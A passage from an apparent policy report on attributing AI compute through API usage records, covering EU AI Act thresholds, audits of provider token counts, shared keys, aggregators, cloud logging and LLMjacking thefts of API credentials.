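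- For a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

A customer would have to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on about 5.6 trillion tokens to reach the higher limit, nearly 2,000 times as many as in the fine-tuning example. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the test and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

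It is also unclear who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API. The Commission says in a footnote that this needs to be assessed case by case, and that control over the model's parameters may be an important factor. The customer never receives the parameters, so the original provider may count as the modifier even though the customer chose the data and paid for the work. The usage record would list the customer in either case.

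The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to restrict access to models and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes. If the original model carries systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the duties that go with that risk.

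Metered inference can also count towards a training threshold. When a developer trains a model on synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, the Commission wants the total to include the compute used to generate that data, including any discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. A developer that generated its samples through an API would find the token counts in its usage records but would need N to convert them into compute.

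### Whether to trust the meter

All these calculations rely on the provider for the token counts and the model's name. Since 2025, several research groups have examined whether a dishonest provider could falsify this information, mostly out of concern that it might overcharge customers.

The count of hidden reasoning tokens is the easiest to falsify, because customers can't count tokens they can't see. A provider could report a higher number than the model used. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls this "token inflation" and describes a similar problem, "call inflation", in services built on AI agents.

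A provider could also overstate the token count for visible text, because there is usually more than one way to split a sentence into tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) showed that a provider could report a split with more tokens than the one its model produced. Charging by the character would remove the incentive to do this, though a provider could still make its model more long-winded. The paper also considers the objection that providers would be unlikely to misreport, since doing so would break their own terms of service and could damage their reputation.

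Researchers have proposed three main ways to audit the counts:

- *CoIn* (2025) has the provider commit to its hidden tokens in a form that an auditor can check and release numerical summaries of their meaning. The auditor verifies the quantity and then tests whether the reasoning is relevant to the answer, in order to catch padding.
- PALACE, the method in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), needs no access to the reasoning. It predicts from the prompt and the answer how long the reasoning should have been, so that an auditor can question a count that is far from the prediction.
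- Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, have an auditor send a series of requests and keep a running score. The score has no tendency to rise if the provider is honest, but misreporting pushes it up until it crosses a limit. In tests on Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, the method caught dishonest reporting within about 70 outputs, while keeping the chance of accusing an honest provider below 5 per cent.

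Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested all three in *Token Inflation* and found that a provider could still inflate its counts undetected, because the audits rely on evidence that the provider controls. In the most permissive case, the counts could be inflated by an average of 1,469 per cent.

These experiments used simulated dishonesty, so they show what a provider could do, not how often it happens. They also concern overcharging, whereas a provider facing a regulatory limit would be tempted to underreport. Billing offers some protection against underreporting, because a provider that undercounts on its invoices loses money, and one that reports lower figures to the regulator than to its customers leaves two sets of records for an auditor to compare. A regulator therefore has good reason to ask for the billing counts and check some of them with customers.

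A usage record can list the wrong model even when the token count is right. A provider might cut costs by sending some requests to a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one, and unauthorised resellers have the same incentive. If 30 per cent of a customer's tokens went to a model with a tenth of the parameters, the true compute would be 27 per cent below the figure calculated from the record.

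*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compared several ways of detecting substitution, including asking the model what it is, comparing its benchmark results and checking the probabilities it gives to words. It tested them against providers that swapped models at random, evaded benchmarks or limited the information they disclosed. It also covered quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely so that it costs less to run. Quantisation can change a model's quality without changing its FLOP count, because the Commission's method counts every operation equally, regardless of precision.

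Substitution is harder to detect because honest providers also use different settings and hidden instructions that change a model's answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this by examining how the differences are distributed. A change of settings shifts all the answers a little, while partial substitution leaves a few answers that are very unlikely to have come from the advertised model. The method needs only the text of the replies. In tests on real API responses and constructed mixtures, it detected low rates of substitution with few requests and kept false alarms under control.

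Stronger evidence would have to come from something the provider can't alter. Some chips have a sealed area that can sign a statement of which program ran there, and an auditor could use this to confirm the model. Ansari thinks this approach is two to three years from use, since the hardware exists but none of the four providers he examined offers it through its model API. He thinks mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer are roughly five to ten years away.

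### Use that never reaches a meter

Even a perfectly accurate meter covers only the requests that go through it. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, without an account, an API key or a usage record. How much this gap matters depends partly on how good those models are.

The best open-weight models are now about three months behind the best closed models, on one measure. Raschka took each leading open-weight model's score on a benchmark index and found when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

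Other measures show a wider gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Public tests may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Either way, someone who uses an open model to avoid a provider's records is less than a year behind the frontier.

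Running the best of these models privately is also expensive. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips in its configuration for serving it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Hobbyists are therefore limited to much weaker models, while a large company or a government can run the strong ones. If it rents the chips, the cloud company will have a record of the chip-hours, but there may be no outside record if it owns them.

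Some use of open-weight models is also metered, because many companies host them and sell access through APIs, counting tokens as OpenAI does. Tom's Hardware reported that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models, were open-weight. Outsiders can convert token counts into compute more accurately for these models than for closed ones, because the number of active parameters is public.

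The split of inference between APIs and private hosting is much harder to estimate. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads by March 2026, with 153.6 million in February alone, according to Technically. But one download may serve millions of requests or none, and a hosting company's downloads look much like a private user's. OpenRouter's figures cover only hosted use. Epoch AI's estimate of three leading labs' share of global AI compute doesn't show how the rest divides between training, hosted models and private ones.

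Counting private use would require a meter in the chip itself. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track FLOP, but they are meant for debugging, and the chip's low-level software can access them. A tamper-resistant version still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it.

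## Shared keys and authorised intermediaries

Each metered request is recorded under one account, but many people often use the same account. A team of engineers may share one key, a translation app may serve all its users through another, and a cloud company may sell access to one model to thousands of businesses. These arrangements involve no theft, but they can leave the provider unable to tell who used the tokens.

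### Keys that colleagues share

If 40 engineers at a company share one key through a settings file, the provider sees a single key and its total usage. The company's usage page shows the same total, so the company can't divide it among the engineers either unless its own software logs who made each request. The timing of requests might distinguish an overnight job from someone typing, but it won't separate two colleagues in the same office.

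OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* tells customers to give every team member a unique key and warns that sharing keys breaks the terms of use. OpenAI's *Can I share my API key with my teammate/coworker?* recommends a separate project for each team or product, with its own keys and spending limits. Per-person keys show who did the work and per-project keys show what it was for, so a company that wants to know both needs a key for each person in each project.

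Customers who set this up can get quite a detailed breakdown of their usage. OpenAI's *Usage* describes reports in which an organisation can group its token counts by project, user, key and model. According to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, an organisation can have up to 100 workspaces, but usage in the default one has no workspace identifier, so a company that never creates others gets no breakdown by team. Usage of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, is easier to attribute because the tool creates a personal key for each person who signs in with a Console account.

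All of this depends on the company's administrators and staff. If three people use a key in one engineer's name, the provider cannot directly tell. This hardly matters to a regulator that only wants the company's total, since all 40 engineers work for the account holder. It matters more when only some staff have permission to use a restricted model, or when the key reaches someone outside the company, as Fenwick's did.

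### Applications that serve the public

An application's users don't normally have its API key. The application's server adds the key to each user's request and forwards the request to the provider. The provider therefore sees the same key and the server's network address regardless of who wrote the prompt. The application's operator sees the user's login, network address and perhaps payment card. Both companies may fail to notice that one person has ten logins, or that a user is collecting the answers for somebody else.

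OpenAI's remedy is the safety identifier, a string that the application sends with each request to mark which end user it came from. The application creates the string by hashing a username or email address, a calculation that always gives the same result for the same input and is hard to reverse. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them. For people who haven't logged in, the application can send a session number instead, though the same person may then appear as a new user at every visit. Anthropic has a similar field. *Class AnthropicMetadata*, from the documentation of the independent programming library LangChain4j, says that the field helps detect abuse and shouldn't contain names or email addresses.

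OpenAI designed the safety identifier for enforcement, and says it can block one identifier rather than the whole organisation, although it can't currently unblock one. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk threshold gets a warning and then loses access to the model, usually after seven days. That gives applications a reason to send identifiers. But the published fields for usage reports don't include the identifier, so an application can't get token totals for each end user from OpenAI. OpenAI could presumably calculate them from its request records.

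The provider has to trust the application to assign identifiers honestly and consistently. A careless developer might send the same string for every user, or include identifiers in text requests but forget them in image requests, since they don't carry over from one API to another. OpenAI also relies on the application to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. It advises but does not require applications to make users log in, and says that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further.

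### One user among 100,000

Suppose a translation app sends all its 100,000 users' requests with one key and uses 10 billion tokens in a month. One user accounts for 4 billion of those tokens, and the others average about 60,000 each. On a model with 100 billion active parameters, the heavy user's share comes to 8 × 10^20 FLOP.

Without identifiers, a tracker sees a translation company that used 10 billion tokens. If the company mentions that it has 100,000 users, the tracker can calculate an average of 100,000 tokens each, which looks like ordinary public use. The heavy user used 40,000 times that average. A tracker might notice this user from the timing of the traffic. If the heavy user runs a program day and night, it adds about 1,500 tokens a second at all hours, so the app's traffic would dip less at night than expected from people translating menus and emails.

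With identifiers, the tracker sees 100,000 strings, one of which accounts for 4 billion tokens. It can examine the requests made under that string, if the provider has kept them, and ask the app's operator who the user is. It can't tell from the string alone whether the user is a publisher translating its back catalogue or a company collecting training data.

The user can also hide by opening more accounts with the app:

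| Accounts the heavy user opens | Tokens per account | Compared with an ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 billion | 67,000 times as many |
| 100 | 40 million | 670 times as many |
| 10,000 | 400,000 | 7 times as many |

A hundred accounts would still stand out, but ten thousand might not, and the app's own sign-up checks would then matter more than the identifiers. The app may have a financial reason to make those checks. At Moonshot's launch prices for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and with four input tokens for every output token, the heavy user would cost the app $14,400 a month. An app that charges a flat subscription would want to find that user quickly, but one that charges by the token might want to keep them because they bring in the most revenue.

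### Aggregators and customers' own keys

An aggregator such as OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through one account. When OpenRouter sends a request with its own key, the provider bills OpenRouter, and only OpenRouter knows which customer the request came from. OpenRouter knows about that customer's end users only if the customer identifies them.

OpenRouter lets customers attach an ID for each end user. When a provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends a hashed identity that incorporates this ID, never the original. If a customer supplies no ID, all its requests share one identity, so the provider can tell the customer from others but can't tell its users apart. One user's violation can then affect the customer's whole account. As with applications, the provider has to trust OpenRouter to build these identities correctly.

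Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a gateway that routes requests among providers and sends the end user's ID to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. If one provider fails, the gateway sends the same ID to the provider that takes over. A tracker with both providers' records could use the ID to add up one person's use.

Customers can also bring their own key. They open an account with the model provider and give the aggregator a key from that account to use for their requests. The provider then bills the customer directly and can apply its own identity checks. Zencoder's *OpenAI BYOK Issues*, a help page for a coding assistant, warns users who bring an OpenAI key that they may have to pass OpenAI's organisation verification to use GPT-5 models.

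When a customer supplies their own key, the provider's records identify that customer only while the aggregator keeps using the key. According to OpenRouter's *BYOK* ("bring your own key"), if a customer's keys fail or reach a rate limit, OpenRouter by default sends the request through its shared capacity. If a customer uses a billion tokens and 30 per cent of them take that route, the provider records 700 million under the customer's name and the other 300 million as part of OpenRouter's total. The customer can turn this off but must then accept some failed requests.

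*AI Gateway*, a post on Vercel's community forum, reports a test from 1 August 2026 in which the company's gateway used the customer's own OpenAI key for requests with an end-user ID of up to 64 characters, but not for requests with longer IDs. Claude Code attaches a longer ID, containing device, account and session numbers, to every request. An identifier that should have improved attribution therefore stopped the gateway from using the customer's account. Customers who hand over their keys also have to trust the aggregator to store them safely, because a thief who breaks into a gateway may get many companies' keys at once.

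### Cloud platforms as record-keepers

With a cloud platform, the model's developer may not receive the requests. According to AWS's *Data protection*, when a developer delivers a model to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models made by others, AWS copies the software into accounts that AWS owns and operates. The developer has no access to those accounts, Bedrock's logs, or customers' prompts and replies. An end-user ID that Vercel sends with a request to Claude on Bedrock may therefore never reach Anthropic.

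A version of the AWS Service Terms archived by ConductAtlas lets AWS share information about a customer's use of a model, excluding content, with the model's developer. AWS may also share the product metadata in requests with Anthropic, so that Anthropic can attribute usage to products such as Claude Code. This could give Anthropic a good idea of how popular Claude Code is on Bedrock without identifying the end users.

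AWS may know the customer much better than Anthropic does. AWS's customer agreement requires only a valid email address and a form of payment to open an account, but a business that has run its website on AWS for years has left a long record of payments, staff logins and servers. If Fenwick used Claude through Bedrock, AWS could compare the source of a suspicious request with the servers that Fenwick rents from it. According to AWS, Anthropic asks first-time Bedrock customers to fill in a form describing their use case. But customers get access as soon as they submit the form, and one of Bedrock's endpoints doesn't require it. If a customer opened its AWS account last week just to use Claude, AWS has little advantage over Anthropic.

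AWS's agreement also makes the account holder responsible for all activity under the account, including unauthorised use and use by contractors or end users. This helps determine who pays, but it doesn't identify who sent the requests.

### What AWS and Google log

The two platforms differ in how much text they keep and whether they share it with the developer. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's replies to Anthropic, where they would be kept for 30 days and subject to human review. For every earlier model, this data had stayed within AWS. Securosis, a security research firm, objected that regulated businesses and European organisations had chosen Bedrock because model developers couldn't see their data.

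Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* shows that by 1 September AWS had changed its approach and offered a setting under which it does the review itself. AWS's *Data retention* now states that Bedrock shares no content with model developers, even for customers who still have the old setting.

Google applies its strictest logging to models it designates "Advanced AI". Ansari's figure of 60 days comes from the May 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, the contract customers must accept to use these models. On 30 July, Google Cloud cut the period to 30 days. The shorter period could matter in a case like Fenwick's, where a 30-day limit lost about a third of the stranger's prompts and a 60-day limit would have kept them all.

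| | AWS Bedrock | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|
| Models for which the platform keeps all prompts and replies | Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All versions of Claude Fable and Mythos, and of OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna |
| How long it keeps them | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Whether the developer receives them | No | Yes, for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| OpenAI's closed models | Keeps only traffic that an automated check flags | Keeps everything for the families listed above |
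| Claude Opus 4.8 | Keeps nothing | Outside the Advanced AI rules, except in Anthropic's cyber programme |

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes an exemption from retention for eligible large customers until the end of 2026. Google Cloud also allows exemptions if the model's developer approves.

Anthropic can see a customer's Fable 5 prompts if the customer buys through Google, but not if it buys through AWS. Google sends the prompts to Anthropic in real time and in a form designed to prevent tampering. If a company split its use between the two clouds, Anthropic would see only the prompts sent through Google, and neither cloud provider would see the company's use of the other. A regulator that wanted to know the company's total use would have to ask both providers, and also Anthropic if the company had a direct account.

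Google Cloud lets customers keep their own logs of requests to Claude and choose what fraction to save. A 10 per cent sample would easily reveal the translation app's heavy user, but someone who sends 20 requests a month would have a 12 per cent chance of not appearing in that month's log. An auditor also has to trust the customer, who can turn the log off. Google stores its own Advanced AI logs outside the customer's account, which makes them better evidence.

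### Passing duties down the chain

When one company resells to another, the provider can use contracts to impose duties on customers it never deals with. Google's addendum requires a reseller to impose equivalent duties on its customers and give Google the right to enforce them, even though Google isn't a party to the reseller's contracts with them. The duties cover the storage and review of prompts, but not identity checks.

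A provider could pass on KYC duties in the same way. Its contract would require the reseller to verify its customers, make them verify theirs, and keep records that an auditor could inspect. Everyone in the chain would have to carry out the checks, including resellers who would lose a sale by turning a customer away. The provider might discover a failure only after an audit or a complaint. The scheme would not cover unauthorised resellers, since they don't sign such contracts.

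### Names and pseudonyms

Intermediaries have good reasons to keep their customers' names from the model's developer. A customer list is commercially valuable, and the developer may sell a competing product. End users gave their details to an application, perhaps without knowing whose model it uses. AWS makes its customers responsible for giving people privacy notices and obtaining any necessary consent. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs.

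Pseudonyms address much of this objection. The tracker can see that one user of the translation app accounts for 40 per cent of its tokens without learning the user's name. The app's operator can keep the list linking pseudonyms to accounts and disclose a single entry if there is a reason to investigate. The tracker then has to trust the operator to keep the list accurately and produce it when asked.

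How well a pseudonym protects someone depends on how the app creates it. If the app only hashes an email address, anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match. A random identifier, or a hash that includes a secret known only to the app, is safer. But the same person would then have a different pseudonym in every app, so a provider couldn't add up that person's use across apps. Even random identifiers reveal some business information, because the provider can count an app's active users and see whether the number is falling.

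Pseudonyms are probably enough to find a heavy user within one account. Adding up one person's use across several apps would require real names or a common identifier, and it's hard to see why a regulator would need that total for someone who translates a few menus a month.

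## Leaked keys, stolen credentials and exposed endpoints

Account holders may choose to share a key with colleagues or pass on their own customers' requests, but strangers also use accounts without the holder's knowledge. They get hold of a copied key, or find a server that accepts requests from anyone, and run a model at the holder's expense. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after the large language models (LLMs) involved. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) defines it as the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted models through compromised credentials, APIs or exposed endpoints. Morin works for Sysdig, the cloud security firm that coined the term in May 2024.

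The provider treats calls made with stolen credentials as ordinary usage and bills the customer for them, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that providers bill for usage in cycles, so a customer may not notice the theft until the thief has used an enormous number of tokens.

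People were doing this before it had a name. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, Vice's *People Are Pirating GPT-4 By Scraping Exposed API Keys* reported on someone who claimed to have found over 1,000 working OpenAI keys in public code and was giving strangers access to an account with a $150,000 limit. In May 2024, Sysdig warned that a victim's bill could reach $46,000 a day, according to TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers*. Later that year, CyberInsider reported that Sysdig had raised its estimate to over $100,000 a day for the most expensive models and had counted more than 85,000 requests in one day. Victims have since received bills of that size.

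### Keys published by accident

Developers often write a key into a program while testing it, then publish the program with the key still inside. Many publish on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. GitGuardian, a company that scans GitHub for such mistakes, counted 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services in 2025 and put the increase over the previous year at 81 per cent (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026).

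This count covers exposed credentials, and nobody knows how many of them a stranger used. The credentials are for AI-related services in general, so some may not open a model API. The count also leaves out code that companies keep private. GitGuardian found that private code repositories were six times more likely than public ones to contain credentials, according to daily.dev's summary of the report. An outsider would have to break in to read private repositories, but would probably find keys there.

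AI coding tools may be making credential leaks more common. In GitGuardian's data, 3.2 per cent of the code changes made with Claude Code leaked a credential, compared with 1.5 per cent of all public changes. The difference may come from the tool's users rather than the tool itself, because it lets people with little experience of handling keys write and publish software.

Keys can also leak through web pages and phone apps, sometimes through no fault of the developer. For years, Google told developers that certain keys, such as those used to show a map on a website, were safe to publish because they only identified a project for billing. If someone later switched on Gemini, Google's AI model, in the same project, the old key began to work for Gemini too, without any warning from Google. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) reported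 that the firm Truffle Security had found 2,863 live keys of this kind on the public internet. Another firm, Quokka, found over 35,000 different Google keys in 250,000 Android apps, though it didn't establish that all of them opened Gemini. Google told The Hacker News that it now detects and blocks attempts to use leaked keys with Gemini.

The key would rightly have passed a check on the day the developer published the map. The risk appeared later, perhaps when a colleague who had never seen the website turned on a new service. A company that wants to know which of its keys can run a model therefore has to check them again whenever it adds a service, starting with the oldest.

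### Credentials taken by malware

Infostealers are malicious programs that search an infected computer for saved logins and send them to a criminal. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026) examined one collection of this stolen data, released on the messaging app Telegram in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and included thousands of valid session credentials for large technology and AI companies and dozens of valid API keys.

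A session credential keeps a person logged in without asking for the password again. Anyone who copies it appears to the provider as that person, already past the password and any second check. Unit 42 found that intruders who get into an administrator's account create new keys, remove billing limits, and turn off alerts and logging. The provider's records then show a new key that the company seems to have created itself, which looks more legitimate than a sudden rise in activity on an old key.

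Kirk's figures come from a single collection, so they can't be used to estimate how many machines are infected overall. But API keys appear to have been much rarer than session credentials, with perhaps one key for every hundred machines. Stolen keys may become more common. According to SecurityBrief US, Google reported in September 2026 that some infostealers now also take the settings files of AI coding assistants, which can contain keys in plain text. Average prices for stolen AI accounts had more than doubled during the year.

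### Breaches at a supplier

A company that secures its own computers can still lose a key that it gave to somebody else. OpenCode makes a coding agent and runs an optional hosted service called Console. A team saves its OpenAI, Anthropic or Google key in Console, which then calls the provider for the team, so members never see the key. This stops them from copying it, but it puts many teams' keys in one place.

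On the night of 16 October 2026, an intruder got into an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. OpenCode said the break-in might have exposed the keys of 1.4 per cent of Console's users, and emailed them the next morning, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026) reported that some had already found out from their bills. One developer's spending alerts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all went off before he went to bed, according to a post reproduced in Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari*.

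The reported losses were fairly small. One user said strangers had spent $281 on his OpenAI key and $168 on his Anthropic key, and another said he had lost $1,700. OpenCode has not confirmed that anyone copied or used a key, and it hasn't published how many keys or users were affected.

A provider can end up with false records even if its own security never failed. The break-in at OpenCode could have put false entries in the records of three model providers, each of which would have seen only its own part. Console's records wouldn't have shown the extra use, because a thief with a copied key can call the provider directly. But a team could reasonably estimate the theft by subtracting the tokens that passed through Console from the tokens on the provider's bill.

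The identity of the thieves is less clear. OpenCode linked the breach to "a large-scale distillation attack" but didn't explain the connection, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected to using the term for the theft of API keys. The usage records alone can't show who the thieves were, because a company collecting training data and a student looking for a cheap coding assistant would both appear under the victim's name.

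A few days later, on 21 October, attackers published a version of LiteLLM containing malware that looked for AI keys and cloud logins, as Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported. LiteLLM is a free gateway that companies run to pass their requests to many different models, so it often holds keys for several providers. The infected version stayed on the main download site for Python software for less than two hours. In that time people and automated systems downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, and within about four and a half hours the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach.

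The number of victims is probably well below 49,000, since one company's systems may download the same package many times. For comparison, the security firm Hudson Rock linked 153 gigabytes of data stolen in an earlier attack on LiteLLM, in March, to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. A link to a domain doesn't prove that the company lost an AI key.

Customers can also give credentials away inside their prompts, for example by pasting in a settings file and asking a model to fix it. To test what happens to such credentials, the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts containing planted credentials and web links through AI hosting companies between July and November 2026. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so any use of it proved that somebody had read that prompt. Intruders used the planted Amazon keys for tens of thousands of calls, according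 to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*. Those calls weren't necessarily to AI models, but a real customer's model key in one of those prompts would have been just as easy to take.

### Services the victim never used

The largest thefts on record usually start with a credential for a company's whole cloud account. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes cases in finance, retail, technology and transport. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reported that charges in some of these cases passed $100,000 in a day, and that the total at some companies reached $1 million before anyone cut off the intruders.

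Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes a thief who supplied a service that resells stolen access. The thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, or about $2 per call if those calls account for the whole sum. At the price of Claude Opus 5.5, $2 would pay for 300,000 input tokens plus 40,000 output tokens, so these were probably long requests like those coding agents send, rather than chat.

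At the same price, $1 million buys about 140 billion tokens, assuming four input tokens for every output token. Processing them on a model with 100 billion active parameters would take about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The customer in the earlier example, who used 10 billion tokens a month, would need 14 months to use as much. The FLOP estimate is rough because the thief may have chosen a different model, and cached input would lower the figure.

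In several of Mandiant's cases, the intruders turned on AI services that the victim had switched off. A company that has never used AI can then appear in the records as one of the cloud provider's heavier AI customers. It has no earlier usage to compare with the new figure, although the sudden start is itself suspicious. One group also tried to create more keys in its victims' projects and ran up over $100,000 in charges, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. Another kept creating and deleting service accounts, so an investigator would find much of the usage under deleted accounts.

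Some intruders rent chips instead of buying tokens, and some do both. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes an intruder who switched on Google's AI services in a victim's account, applied for a larger allowance of Nvidia chips, and ran several large machines there. A regulator that collected only token counts would miss the work done on those machines. The cloud company's chip-hour records would include that work, but under the victim's name.

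Mandiant learns about thefts from companies that have discovered a break-in and asked for help. Its cases probably miss small thefts, because a company that spends $1 million a month may never notice an extra $5,000. Jamie Collier, an adviser in Google's threat intelligence group, said the group had seen only a few incidents at the start of 2026 and now saw a whole criminal ecosystem. Some of that growth may come from companies getting better at recognising the problem. No security firm cited here, including Google, has measured what share of all API use is stolen, and several sell the defences they recommend.

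### Endpoints open to anyone

A stranger doesn't always need a credential to use a model. Fenwick's website assistant relies on a back end, the program on its server that adds the API key to each visitor's question. If this program answers requests from any software, not just Fenwick's own web page, and sets no limit on their number, a stranger can use the model through Fenwick's server without seeing the key.

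The requests come from Fenwick's own machine, as they do in a break-in at the server, so expiring keys, allow-lists and sender-bound credentials don't stop them. The best place to stop the stranger is the back end, which could require visitors to log in or limit each visitor's use.

In the winter of 2025–26, the firm Pillar Security uncovered a campaign called Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Its targets included unprotected chatbot back ends, according to the technology news site Techzine. Pillar used honeypots, which are decoy servers that look like poorly protected AI systems and record whoever tries to use them. The honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions over about five weeks, an average of 972 a day. Pillar linked the campaign to a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 model providers.

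The 35,000 sessions show that people are constantly searching for open endpoints, but they don't show how much compute anyone stole. A decoy attracts attackers by design, and a session may have been only a quick test. By the end of January, 60 per cent of the traffic came from a separate campaign seeking servers that connect models to a company's files and databases, rather than free use of a model.

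Counts of open servers are harder to find, and the best available figure covers only LiteLLM gateways. The firm Hunt.io found over 33,000 of them facing the internet around the time of the March attack, according to Techzine's *TeamPCP vergiftigt Python-libraries via supply chain-aanval*. A gateway can be reachable from anywhere and still require a key from every caller, so the number that would serve a stranger is lower, perhaps much lower.

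Other companies run open-weight models on their own machines, often with a program called Ollama, and some leave these servers open by mistake. Le Café du Geek's *LLMjacking* reported that Google found intruders looking for such servers to install their own models on. The owner then pays for the electricity and supplies the chip time, but gets no itemised bill for the intruder's use. If the machine is normally idle at night, the owner might not notice for months.

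### How theft distorts the victim's record

The effect on a customer's record depends on the size of the theft compared with the customer's own use:

share of the record that is not the customer's = stolen use ÷ (own use + stolen use)

If a firm normally spends $100,000 a month and thieves use another $1 million on its account in one month, the bill for that month is $1.1 million, of which 91 per cent is stolen use. Over the whole year, the firm's own use comes to $1.2 million and the stolen share falls to 45 per cent, so even an annual report would show nearly double the firm's real use.

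| Customer's own use in the month | Stolen use | Share of the record that is not its own |
|---|---|---|
| $180 | $82,314 | 99.8% |
| $100,000 | $50,000 | 33% |
| $100,000 | $1 million | 91% |
| $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| $10 million | $1 million | 9% |

The figures in the top row come from three developers in Mexico who usually spent about $180 a month with Google, until somebody used their key for two days in February 2026 and ran up a bill of about $82,000 (Maruccia, *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*). Theft distorts small customers' records most because a thief's use depends on what the account allows, not on what the customer needs.

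Spending is only a rough guide to token use. Suppose the thief picks a model that costs five times as much per token as the one the firm spends $100,000 on. The firm's $100,000 then buys as many tokens as $500,000 would at the thief's price, so the stolen share of the month's tokens is 67 per cent instead of 91. If the expensive model also needs five times as much compute per token, the stolen share of compute is still 91 per cent.

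Each theft makes the victim's total too high and the thief's too low by the same amount. If a regulator asked for every customer that spent over $500,000 in the month, the list would include the firm and leave out the thief. If the thief had spread the $1 million over 20 such firms, none of them would reach the threshold, and the list would look normal.

### Wrong names, missing names and missing use

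Theft through a stolen key puts usage under the wrong name, but an open endpoint can cause two other kinds of error. They affect a tracker's figures differently:

| Error | Typical cause | Effect on the figures | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage under the wrong name | A stolen key, or a service that an intruder switched on | The provider's total is right, but the customers' shares are wrong | Take the usage off the victim and list it as unknown |
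| Usage with no name | A gateway that counts tokens but doesn't ask who is calling | The total is right, but nobody can divide it among users | Require a login from then on; past use stays unknown |
| Usage that no provider meters | An open server running its owner's copy of a model | The total is too low | Estimate from chip-hours, if anyone recorded them |

The errors can overlap. When a stranger uses the open back end of Fenwick's assistant, the provider wrongly records Fenwick as the user, and Fenwick doesn't know who the user is. Fenwick may have a network address for each request, but it can't reliably tell the stranger from a customer.

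Better key security reduces only the usage recorded under the wrong name. It might also push some thieves towards open servers, where the providers' totals would not include their usage. A fall in reported thefts would therefore be weak evidence that unauthorized users were using less compute.

### How far the defences shorten the false record

A false record grows from the stranger's first request until the credential stops working. In Mandiant's eight-hour case, it grew by about $125,000 an hour. The stranger in Fenwick's case was far slower, using 600 million tokens over four weeks. The usual defences work differently at these two speeds.

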